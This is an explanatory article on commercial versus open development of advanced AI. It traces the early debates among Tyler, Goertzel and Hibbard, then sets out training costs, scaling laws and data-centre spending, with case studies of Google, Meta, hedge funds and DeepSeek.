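# Commercial versus open development of machine intelligence: who can pay for it, who controls it and who benefits

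## What do commercial and open development mean, and how did the argument begin?

The debate over commercial and open development of machine intelligence concerns who builds advanced artificial intelligence (AI), who pays for the work, and what the builder then shares with others. It took shape on personal websites, at small conferences and in futurist journals around 2010, years before the current AI industry existed. Some writers expected wealthy organisations, such as search companies and investment firms, to build advanced AI first. Others feared that if this happened, the gains would go to the owners and the developer would keep control, so they wanted developers to publish their designs.

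### What a developer can release

Today's AI models are very large mathematical functions. A model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers (often many billions of them) that a training program adjusts until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, for instance by *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

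A *proprietary* or closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer. Anthropic's Claude is a current example. Customers send requests through an app, or from their own software through an application programming interface (API). The model runs in data centres operated by Anthropic or its cloud partners, and the customer receives only the answer. The developer can therefore set the price, log requests, refuse some of them, and replace or withdraw the model.

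An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone may download, usually without the training data or the full training code. The Chinese company Alibaba releases many of its Qwen models this way. In November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison wrote about running one of them, Qwen 3.8 27B, which has roughly 27 billion weights, on his laptop. Alibaba cannot turn off a copy on somebody's laptop, though the laptop's owner lacks the data needed to repeat the training.

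He would need a *fully open* model for that, meaning one that comes with its weights, training data and code. The usual example is the Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit in Seattle.

In the older texts, "open source" AI has a slightly different meaning. It mostly refers to programs that people write, where the source code is the system. The code is the smaller part of a trained model, and someone who has it without the weights still has to pay the whole cost of training. So an argument from 2008 for publishing the design of an AI does not automatically apply to a company that publishes weights but keeps the data private.

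### Who pays is a separate question

Both commercial and non-commercial development can be open or closed, although "commercial versus open" sounds like a choice between two things.

| | Closed release | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| **Commercial funding** | Claude: Anthropic keeps the weights and sells access | Qwen 3.8 27B: Alibaba pays for the training and lets anyone download the weights |
| **Non-commercial funding** | A system that an intelligence agency builds for its own use | Olmo: a nonprofit publishes weights, data and code |

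Much of the early argument was between closed commercial development and open non-commercial development. The other two combinations complicate both positions. A profit-seeking firm can give its weights away and a government can build in secret, so the source of funding does not determine whether a model is open.

### "Follow the money"

Tim Tyler states the funding argument most plainly in his talk *On General Machine Intelligence Strategies*, which he put online with a transcript. He was answering people who wanted to build a general-purpose machine intelligence directly and called ordinary application software "narrow". One of them was Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who co-founded the open-source project OpenCog in 2008 and appears on film in the talk. These researchers called their goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the breadth of a human mind.

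Tyler thought that the first superintelligent machine would probably come from a narrow project, run by a large organisation with a specific mission, such as a search engine, a stock-market investment firm or a government security service like the US National Security Agency (NSA). These, he said, were most likely to have "the money, manpower and motivation". A narrow project covers its costs early, so it attracts a larger research budget and gets better hardware sooner. But a system eventually needs broad intelligence to excel at searching the web or trading shares. Tyler compared the process to a wedge, which must be narrow at the tip to get in.

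He had another reason, less to do with budgets. Human labour is cheap, and computers had so far succeeded by doing what brains do badly. No human could do the job of a search engine, so a company that builds one never has to show that its machine is better value than a person. A company building an artificial office worker has to show this from the start.

Tyler gave no figures, so the talk is best read as a reasoned forecast. It is less about business than its heading suggests, since Tyler's candidates include the NSA, which has no shareholders and sells nothing. The candidates all have a large budget and a hard problem to solve.

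A companion text on the same website, *The Awakening Marketplace*, sorts the possibilities into "super librarian", "super security" and "super trader" scenarios. It adds an ingredient that the talk omits, training data. A search company has plenty of data and hardware, and it has to search intelligently to keep its customers. Governments already had enormous computers in secret facilities, and nobody free to talk about those projects knew how far they had got.

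In the talk, Tyler did not mention Facebook and did not explicitly mention hedge funds. Both appear elsewhere, mostly on LessWrong, a forum where many people interested in the future of AI wrote. One post there, *I know when the Singularity will occur*, declared that Google had already won the race. It argued that Google had the most computing power, the best group of researchers and the largest library of scanned books, and that a newcomer with a billion dollars would start 15 years and some $299 billion behind. It named Microsoft and the NSA as the other contenders. The author then withdrew most of this in an addendum, claiming only that Google was more likely to win than any other single candidate.

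The better argument in that post is about precedent. The moon landing and the first sequence of the human genome both took very large investments. A clever individual could in principle have invented cheap sequencing in the 1990s and read the genome alone, but nobody did. If AI resembles those projects, it will most likely come from one of the big spenders. A commenter objected that the most likely winner may still be unlikely to win, like someone who holds ten of the thousand tickets in a lottery when nobody else holds as many. In the same comments, one reader pointed to Facebook's advertising revenue and its recruitment of machine-learning experts, but he too would have bet on Google.

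Hedge funds also come up in the comments on another LessWrong post, *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*. Its author was puzzled that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known figure at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit, seemed to believe that such a group could beat Google or the US Department of Defense to human-level AI. One commenter guessed that the easiest path was to throw people and computing power at the problem, and that China, the NSA, Google or the bank Goldman Sachs might well succeed that way with the computers of 35 years later, without any deep insight. But the commenter did not think money settled the matter, because hedge funds, the NSA and Google did not select their staff for philosophical ability, so a small institute might collect the best people of that kind and get there first.

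### The people who thought it would be cheap

In the blog post *What would it take to move rapidly*, Goertzel (2010) estimated the cost of quickly building an "AGI toddler", a childlike system that researchers could then teach and build upon. He wanted 33 people, including about ten AI programmers, five infrastructure programmers and a system administrator. At $130,000 per person, including overheads, they would cost $4.3 million a year, which he rounded up to $5 million to cover hardware and an office. Five years would cost $25 million in the United States, and perhaps $10 million to $13 million elsewhere. The team would use OpenCog, software whose code anyone could read. Goertzel budgeted little for hardware because he assumed that existing computers were good enough and that the main shortage was of skilled people with time to carry out a design he already had.

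He was not alone in this. In 2009 he and two co-authors surveyed 21 participants at AGI-09, a specialist conference in Washington. One question was how $100 billion a year in research funding would affect when human-level AI arrived. *How Long Till Human-Level AI* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that most respondents did not expect the money to help much. Several thought it would slow the field down, because scholars would turn to administration and fund-raising. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people. The journal version, *How long until human-level AI* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), adds that respondents were most sceptical about money concentrated on a few approaches.

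The survey is weaker evidence than it looks. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a later summary by a research group that collects AI forecasts, confirms that the hypothetical funding moved the predicted dates by only a few years. But it also notes that, because of a typing error, some participants were asked about $1 billion instead of $100 billion, and that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about timing. Goertzel and his co-authors argued that the participants' doubts about the money were very likely sincere, because they were the people who would have received it. That may be true, but most of them also had small projects of their own that made sense only if insight mattered more than spending.

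### What the advocates of openness feared

The fullest early statement of the two worries, about benefit and about control, is *Open Source AI*, a short paper by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He presented it at the first AGI conference in 2008. Hibbard began with economics, predicting that machines would do every job better than people and leave everyone unemployed. The machines would "create great wealth for their owners" and take away most people's means of supporting themselves. People would also be able to buy artificial extensions to their brains, so their intelligence would depend on what they could afford. Those who could not pay would no longer understand the people who run things, and would drop out of politics. Hibbard thought it as important to guard against a small group using AI to rule everybody else as against the AI itself.

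Hibbard's remedy rests on the idea of an agent, someone who acts on behalf of others. Legislators are agents of the voters, and company executives are agents of the owners. Agents may put their own interests ahead of those of the people they represent, and the standard protection is to let those people see what their agents are doing. Hibbard argued that the designers of a superhuman AI, and the people who control the resources for it, act on behalf of all humanity whether they like it or not, because the results will affect everyone. Neither law nor public opinion recognised this. He wanted both to change, and he wanted these agents to work transparently and publish the AI's design. Publication would also let as many people as possible look for errors.

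Publishing a design also makes it available to malicious or careless people. Hibbard answered that benign developers would have to outcompete them, and he expected they would, since democratic governments "control technological resources much greater than any other institution". He assumed that years or decades would pass between the first human-level system and any explosive increase in machine intelligence, leaving time for a political response. He also rejected the comparison with nuclear secrets, arguing that an elite has reason not to use nuclear weapons because it destroys productive capacity and loses its legitimacy if it does, whereas using AI selfishly only makes it more powerful.

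Hibbard therefore agreed with Tyler that resources would decide the race, but disagreed about who had them. He offered modest evidence in favour of openness, which he himself called anecdotal. He had released his visualisation software as open source since 1989 and found its users generous and helpful.

The paper's remedy does not fully address its complaint. A published design shows the public what the machine is for, but it does not pay an unemployed person's rent, and it is of little direct use to somebody without the computers to run it. For the economic problem, Hibbard looked to changes in law and in the economic system. His later papers separated transparency further from the economic problem. Hibbard (2015), *AI Development Should Be More Transparent*, described how much Google, Facebook and Amazon already knew about hundreds of millions of people. Five months later, Hibbard (2016),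 *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that only a few institutions would have the computing power for the first human-level AI, and that their lead would grow as they used intelligence to earn money and money to buy more intelligence. By then he feared persuasion most. Many internet services are free because advertisers and political campaigns pay for them, and a machine that converses could work the sponsor's message into the conversation. He was content for honest developers to get rich as long as the AI was transparent.

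Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, asked only which route is safer. Their "closed approach" is a select group working in a top-secret installation, and their "open approach" is a public software project like Linux. They were working on OpenCog and said they leaned towards openness, but did not claim to have proved the case. They cited their distrust of elites that claim to know what is best for everyone, and the programmers' maxim that with enough people looking, every bug is easy for someone. They added that secrecy gives less protection than it seems to, because an outsider may seize the project by force, its leadership may be subverted, or a member may defect and take the knowledge along.

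Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged the danger that a terrorist group would copy open code and build something destructive from it. They replied that instructions for many dangerous technologies were already public and that terrorists made little use of them, apparently because few people who join such groups can turn published science into working machines. They admitted that nobody could say how far this argument could be relied on. The argument also depends on the work remaining difficult, and a finished model that runs on a laptop takes much less skill to use than a research design does.

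Their paper discusses commercial AI mainly as a reason why governments would not stop development. They argue that Wall Street firms would never give up their AI trading systems while foreign rivals kept theirs, and that no inspector could stop a hedge-fund programmer from slipping better machine-learning code into a permitted program. In the AGI-09 survey, Goertzel and colleagues had already asked respondents to estimate the chance of a bad outcome for humanity if the first machine to pass the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass as a human) came from an open-source project, the US military or a profit-seeking company. Only four of the 21 gave the same figure for all three, and the others disagreed about which was worst.

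By 2015 some wealthy people also worried about who would own machine intelligence. When Sam Altman helped launch OpenAI as a nonprofit, he contrasted it with a company that has to enrich its shareholders, in an interview that Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open* (2015) quoted. But Goertzel soon pointed out that OpenAI had not committed itself to long-term openness.

### Four claims

People on both sides tended to make several claims at once, and it is possible to accept some and reject the rest. Four of these claims can be checked separately.

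1. **Capability follows money.** Tyler assumed this, and so did Hibbard. Goertzel's $25 million budget amounts to a denial. The evidence to look for is what it cost to build *frontier models*, the most capable of their date, and whether any cheap project matched them.

2. **Firms have the money.** This could be false even if capability does follow money. Tyler left room for security services, and Hibbard expected democratic governments to outspend everybody. It is a matter of comparing what companies, states and charities in fact spent.

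3. **A proprietary route benefits mainly the shareholders.** Hibbard's warning of 2008 was about owners in general. Checking it means finding out how much of a model's value the seller keeps and how much goes to customers who would have paid more than the price, and also who the shareholders are.

4. **A proprietary route gives the developer control.** Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, has since made this complaint together with the one about benefit, warning that AI from behind closed corporate doors would centralise control and could spread the gains unequally. "Control" covers at least two things here. A developer that keeps the weights decides how other people may use the model. Whether anyone else, such as an investor, a court or a government, can tell the developer what to do is a different matter, and publishing the weights would not settle it.

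## How much money does an advanced AI system take to build?

Goertzel's 2010 budget set aside little for hardware. Computing has since become the leading developers' largest expense. They keep buying more because they can predict fairly well how much each increase will improve a model.

### Why more computing makes a better model

A language model learns by repeatedly guessing the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. Its *loss* measures how bad the guesses are. *Training compute* is the total number of calculations this learning takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

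In experiments, loss falls smoothly as training compute grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form of this *scaling law*:

loss = floor + a × compute^(−α)

The floor is the part of the loss that more computing cannot remove, because nobody can predict the next word of ordinary writing with certainty. The loss above the floor is the *reducible loss*. The constant *a* sets its initial size, and the exponent α (alpha) determines how quickly it shrinks.

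For language models, α, the exponent relating reducible loss to compute, is small. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) puts it at about 0.054. If α is 0.05, ten times as much compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which removes 11% of it. Each further tenfold increase removes 11% of what remains. A developer who starts with a $1 million training run would have to pay $10 million for the first reduction, $100 million for the second and $1 billion for the third, and about 71% of the original reducible loss would still be there. Halving the original reducible loss would take roughly a million times the original compute.

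The 0.05 is only an illustration. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curve without a floor, and other experiments give other slopes. The law is a pattern in the data, and nobody has proved that it holds beyond the range researchers have tested.

Spending ten times as much for an 11% reduction in reducible loss may still be worthwhile, because customers pay for what a model can do, and this can keep improving when the loss barely falls. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), image models kept getting better at classifying pictures as they grew, even when their loss had almost reached its minimum. OpenAI has historically used around 100 times more training compute for each whole-number generation of GPT, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. An increase of roughly that size separates GPT-3 from GPT-4,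 although with α at 0.05 a hundredfold increase removes only about a fifth of the reducible loss.

Developers need text to train on as well as computing power. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which the best model size and the best amount of text each grew roughly with the square root of compute. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a model about three times larger on about three times as much text, but good text is becoming scarce.

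### What a developer pays for

There are several defensible figures for what GPT-4 cost, and *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives three. The team came from Stanford University and Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development.

The preferred method starts with the price of the chips, servers and networking, counts only the value they lose during the training run, and adds the cost of electricity. It assumes that hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year because better chips keep arriving. By this method, GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, while buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. The owner still has the chips when the run ends, but someone has to find the $800 million first, so the larger figure is a better guide to who can afford to build such a system. The second method multiplies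 chip-hours by cloud companies' rental prices and gives results about twice as high on average.

Cottier and colleagues then applied the preferred method to 41 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. They found that the cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If that continued, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Outsiders will find this hard to check because, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size, training data or training time of several of their largest models. Training compute also does not rise with every new model. GPT-5, for example, took less than GPT-4.5.

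Before the final training run, which produces the model people use, a developer runs many smaller experiments to find out which ideas work and trains some models that it never releases. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on *inference* (running finished models for users). Those totals come from investor documents that journalists saw and include a projection for the last months of the year.

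Epoch had to make its own estimates for the final training runs. It estimated that GPT-4.5's run used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives about $130 million, and the high ones about $1.2 billion. Epoch's central estimate for the final runs of all the models OpenAI released in the period was about $500 million, or a tenth of the spending on research computing.

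OpenAI might have been unusual. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the analysis for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Developer | Research computing over about a year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
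| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The MiniMax share depends heavily on one video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model's family, the share falls to about 12%. Even so, none of the three companies spent close to half of its research computing on final runs. Cottier and colleagues had assumed that a model's total computing was 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run. The newer figures imply 4 to 10 times, although they also include general research that can't be attributed to any single model. An estimate of what a model "cost to train" may therefore leave out most of what its developer spent.

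Staff are the other large expense. Cottier and colleagues estimated the whole development cost of four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, counting company shares as pay, while hardware accounted for 47% to 64% and energy for only 2% to 6%. GPT-3 had 25 listed contributors and used up about $4 million of hardware value, including experiments, compared with 284 contributors and $90 million for GPT-4.

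Goertzel's planned team of 33 was about as large as the one that built GPT-3, a leading model in 2020. He was wrong about the computers, because GPT-3 needed chips that did not exist in 2010. Buying hardware on this scale typically costs a developer ten to a hundred times as much as the depreciation from one training run.

The cost of data is the least certain. Cottier and colleagues left out what developers pay to acquire it. Some of the cost is now counted as computing, because developers use existing models to generate training text. Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that such text can fully replace human writing in the main phase of training, so developers cannot rely on it to make up for a shortage of human writing.

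Once a model is popular, inference becomes a large expense too. In October 2026 Anthropic published its accounts in preparation for selling shares to the public. It had spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, for training and inference together, against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Since the end of 2025 it had also committed $417 billion to future computing, under agreements that run for up to 20 years, and it must make many of those payments even if it does not use the capacity. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports. Inference brings in revenue as customers use the model, but a developer has to pay for experiments and training before it knows whether anyone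 will want the result.

### What the largest companies spend

Most of this computing takes place in data centres owned by a few very large companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up these companies' forecasts of their capital spending, which is spending on buildings and long-lived equipment. At the end of October 2026, Amazon expected to spend $220 billion that year, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, for a total of $720–740 billion. In the third quarter, the four spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

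Even these companies are spending nearly all the cash their operations generate. In the first nine months of 2026, their capital spending was $496.7 billion and their operating cash flow was $498 billion, according to the Turkish finance report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier, their operating cash flow exceeded their capital spending by $144 billion. Amazon's cash flow after investment fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the past year (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Bank of America nevertheless expects that the big data-centre operators could spend as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

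The $740 billion covers more than building AI, because the same data centres also run websites, company software and other people's models. Microsoft still cannot meet all its customers' demand. But a company that owns hundreds of thousands of chips can choose to use them for training, an option that a university does not have.

Stanford HAI counted 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them (91.6%), companies and universities produced five together, and academia produced one on its own. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. The count relies on a list that Epoch compiles by hand, choosing models that advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or attracted many citations. A different definition of "notable" would change the percentages, but only a very different one would overturn companies' 87-to-one lead over academia.

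### Getting the same result for less

Building an advanced AI system takes more than money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three inputs: compute, data and algorithmic advances, which are better methods of designing and training models. These methods raise *algorithmic efficiency*, so a developer needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. It is widely agreed that algorithmic efficiency has improved quickly. Published estimates of the rate range from 3 to 60 times a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026).

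Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted statistical curves to the loss of past models to estimate how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given loss falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many tests on one scale and compared models by their scores. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked what users pay to run a model that reaches a given score, then tried to remove the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combined four estimates, giving priority to the efficiency of running models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked for the model that had reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far.

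| Estimate | What has to stay fixed | What gets cheaper | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Performance on a task | Mainly running a model | about 2.5× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss | Training | about 3× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Test score | Running an open-weight model | about 3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Score on a common scale | Training | about 6× |
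| MIRI | Score on an index of tests | Training, for the cheapest model so far | about 60× |

The agreement near 3 is weaker than it looks, because some of those figures are for training and others are for use. The figures are also imprecise. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that compute needs halve every 7.8 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. That interval corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.6 and 256 times.

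MIRI's figure of 60 is so high partly because it measures catching up. A latecomer can train its model on text written by a stronger model, and its total leaves out the stronger model's cost. The figure is also an average that weights capability levels by the researcher's own judgement. In the *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* discussion on LessWrong, a commenter calculated gains of 16 to 26 times a year for three of those levels, and thought even these were perhaps slightly high. The data also leave out closed models whose training compute outsiders can't estimate well.

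A more serious problem for judging who can afford to compete is that all these figures assume every developer benefits from gains in efficiency. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then trained small language models, removed modern improvements one at a time, and measured how much extra compute the models required each time. Together, the improvements they tested made training less than ten times more efficient. From other people's work, they estimated that the improvements they had not tested would add less than another factor of ten.

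Most of the missing gain appeared only as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extending the curves to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that the change of design reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350. That change and a better balance between model size and data made up 88% of the progress they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

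They extrapolate a long way, since their largest model had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model. If they are right, though, a small laboratory gets only a modest saving from the newest methods, while a company with a huge cluster gets an enormous one. Discovering new methods may also require large computers. A University of Chicago team found in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that historically the largest advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate.

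### The first to arrive and those who follow

AI is getting more expensive each year for developers trying to be the first to reach a new level of capability, but cheaper for those trying to match a level that somebody else reached last year.

Suppose the final training run for one year's best model costs $100 million. If the cost of the largest runs keeps growing by 2.4 times a year, the leader's final run will cost about $1.4 billion three years later. If efficiency improves by 3 times a year, a follower could by then match the original model for under $4 million, even without cheaper chips. The follower may also be able to skip many of the experiments, since the leader has shown what works. A company that copies should therefore spend a larger share of its computing on final runs. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax did and Z.ai did not, but their figures cover only three companies, too few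 to settle the question.

Costs have also fallen for users. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running a frontier model fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year for a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Nonprofits can benefit too. On several tests, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI with nearly 90 times as many weights. Stanford HAI attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of Olmo's training data. The best-known case of efficient development is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that seemed to catch up with an OpenAI model within months while using less training compute.

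Better methods do not reduce the leading company's spending, because it uses them and also spends more. It has little choice if it wants to stay ahead. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* observes that abilities that appear at the frontier are likely to be widely available in less than a year. A company therefore cannot rely for long on a model that has stopped improving.

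Tyler forecast who would build the first superintelligent machine, so the rising cost is the relevant one, and it favours very wealthy organisations. Goertzel's $25 million could buy a capable system today, but only after others had spent billions learning how to build it.

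## Were Google, Facebook and hedge funds the ones who built it?

Nobody around 2010 could have named OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers of 2026, because neither existed yet. Google, Facebook and hedge funds already existed and had money, and all have played some part in AI since. Tyler was forecasting a superintelligent machine, which by most accounts nobody has built yet, so we can only say who has built the most capable systems so far.

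### Google

DeepMind started in London in 2010 under Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video-game entrepreneur. Its mission was "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". In 2013 it showed a program that had taught itself to play seven Atari games, three of them better than people. According to *Inside big tech's quest for human-level A.I* (Kahn, 2020), Google bought the company a year later for a reported $650 million, although DeepMind had no product or revenue.

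DeepMind gained a very large budget. Its administrative expenses for 2018, including staff and computing, were $746 million, more than Google had reportedly paid for the company. By January 2020 it employed about 900 people. In 2016 its program AlphaGo had beaten the world's best player of the board game Go, which most AI researchers had expected to take at least another decade. Google's gain is less clear. AlphaGo's success made Google look like the leader in AI generally, which helped it recruit researchers and may have helped it sell cloud computing. Google Brain, the company's other AI laboratory, had more obvious commercial value because its algorithms improved Google's search engine, maps and translation.

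All this fits the forecast about funding better than the one about method. Tyler expected a search company to widen its search engine gradually until the system had general intelligence. Google instead paid for DeepMind, a separate group that had aimed at general intelligence from the start and did not have to cover its costs.

The transformer is a better example of his wedge. Researchers at Google published this design in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, a narrow problem with an obvious use. It turned out to work for almost any kind of text, and later for images and sound. But because Google had published it, competitors could use it too. OpenAI, a much smaller company, built its GPT models on the transformer (the T in the name) and released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, before Google had opened a comparable product to the general public.

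Google has since regained much of its position. Its Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude for many of the same business customers, and only OpenAI had more models in Stanford HAI's count for 2025. The LessWrong post that declared Google the winner was wrong, but the modest claim in its addendum, that Google was more likely to win than any other single candidate, still looks reasonable.

### Facebook

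Facebook also tried to buy DeepMind. Around the same time, it set up its own AI laboratory under Yann LeCun, one of the field's top researchers. So it had plenty of money and an early start. The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, later became known for Llama, a family of open-weight models.

Meta's largest Llama model of 2024 is a good test of what the company's money bought. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares that model, Llama 3.1 405B, with DeepSeek's V3. Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, while V3 took 2.788 million on weaker chips and performed as well or better. The models' designs explain most of the difference in chip-hours. Llama uses all of its 405 billion weights for every fragment of text, whereas V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion at a time, an arrangement engineers call a *mixture of experts*. Llama therefore needs about 11 times as much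 computing per fragment, and its training took about 11 times as many chip-hours.

Meta released its model about five months earlier, and the follower usually has the easier job. Still, the extra computing did not give Meta a better model than that of a company with far less to spend. Meta was one of the four biggest spenders on data centres in 2026, but it was not among the three developers with the most notable models in Stanford's count for 2025. That count is a rough guide, since a company can release few models and still have a good one. The people who named Facebook were right that it would be a serious contender, but it has not been the leader.

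### The hedge funds

Two Sigma, a hedge fund in New York, manages about $80 billion and employs about 2,000 people. It uses machine learning and large networks of computers to choose its trades. Renaissance Technologies became known for finding statistical patterns in market prices, while Bridgewater is better known for betting on large economic trends. None of the three is publicly known to have built a frontier model. One of them could have done so in secret, because hedge funds guard their methods closely, but it would have needed thousands of specialised chips and a large research staff.

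The hedge funds' business probably explains this. A trading method makes money only while few others know about it. A fund can also bet only so much on one pattern before its own trades move the price, which limits how much it can earn from better predictions. A company that trains a good language model, however, can sell it to millions of customers.

Tyler expected excellent trading to require broad intelligence eventually, but so far the funds seem to have done well without building it. A fund that wants software to read company reports or write code can rent a model from OpenAI or Anthropic for a tiny fraction of the cost of training one. This is an inference from the funds' incentives, since they say little about their research.

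### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

One hedge fund did produce a general model. Liang Wenfeng and two university classmates began trading during the global financial crisis, and in 2016 they set up High-Flyer, a Chinese fund that trades with mathematical models. Liang also used the fund to build large computing clusters. In 2023 he founded DeepSeek as an offshoot of High-Flyer's AI research unit, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026).

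High-Flyer was not an especially rich fund. It managed about $10 billion at the end of 2025, an eighth of Two Sigma's total, and had 160 employees in 2021. The more important difference was that its founder wanted to build artificial general intelligence. Jiang reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026) that he was still telling investors this in May 2026.

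DeepSeek therefore supports only half of the prediction about hedge funds. A fund supplied the money, the first researchers and the computers, as Tyler would have expected. But Liang started a separate company to build a general intelligence, rather than developing one from the fund's trading software.

DeepSeek became famous for the low cost of V3, released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates that cost by multiplying the hours of chip use by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The table adds the corresponding figures for R1, the reasoning model that followed in January 2025.

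| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: learning to predict text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: learning to answer well | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **V3 in total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |
| R1, including an experimental version and training data | about 147,000 | about $0.29 million |

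The first stage took less than two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion *tokens*, the pieces a language model splits text into.

Some people doubted these numbers, but the hours are about right for a model of this kind. As a rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per token for each weight in use:

6 × 37 billion weights × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

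*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately estimates 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 2.5 million chip-hours. It puts the cost at only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computing. The estimate relies on DeepSeek's own description of the model, so it is a plausibility check and not an audit.

The $5.6 million covers only the final training run. DeepSeek stated plainly that it left out earlier research and experiments, and the figure also excludes salaries and the cost of acquiring data. The $2 rental price is hypothetical, because DeepSeek used its own cluster. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from an early model in the R1 series, and the total doesn't include the cost of training that model.

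The missing research could easily have cost several times as much as the final run. If V3's final run took up the same share of research computing as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek would have spent between $25 million and $58 million in total, which is still roughly 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. This is only an illustration, because those shares cover a year's work on several models.

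R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and its cost comes on top of V3's. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how they started with the version of V3 that had only learned to predict text. They gave it questions whose answers a program could check and rewarded it for correct ones. This training raised the score of the experimental version, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on a difficult American mathematics competition.

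*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips, training R1 took about 80 hours on the same number, and producing training data took another 5,000 chip-hours. At the price per chip-hour assumed for V3, this comes to about $0.29 million, which is what R1 cost a company that already had V3. Including V3, the total is $5.9 million.

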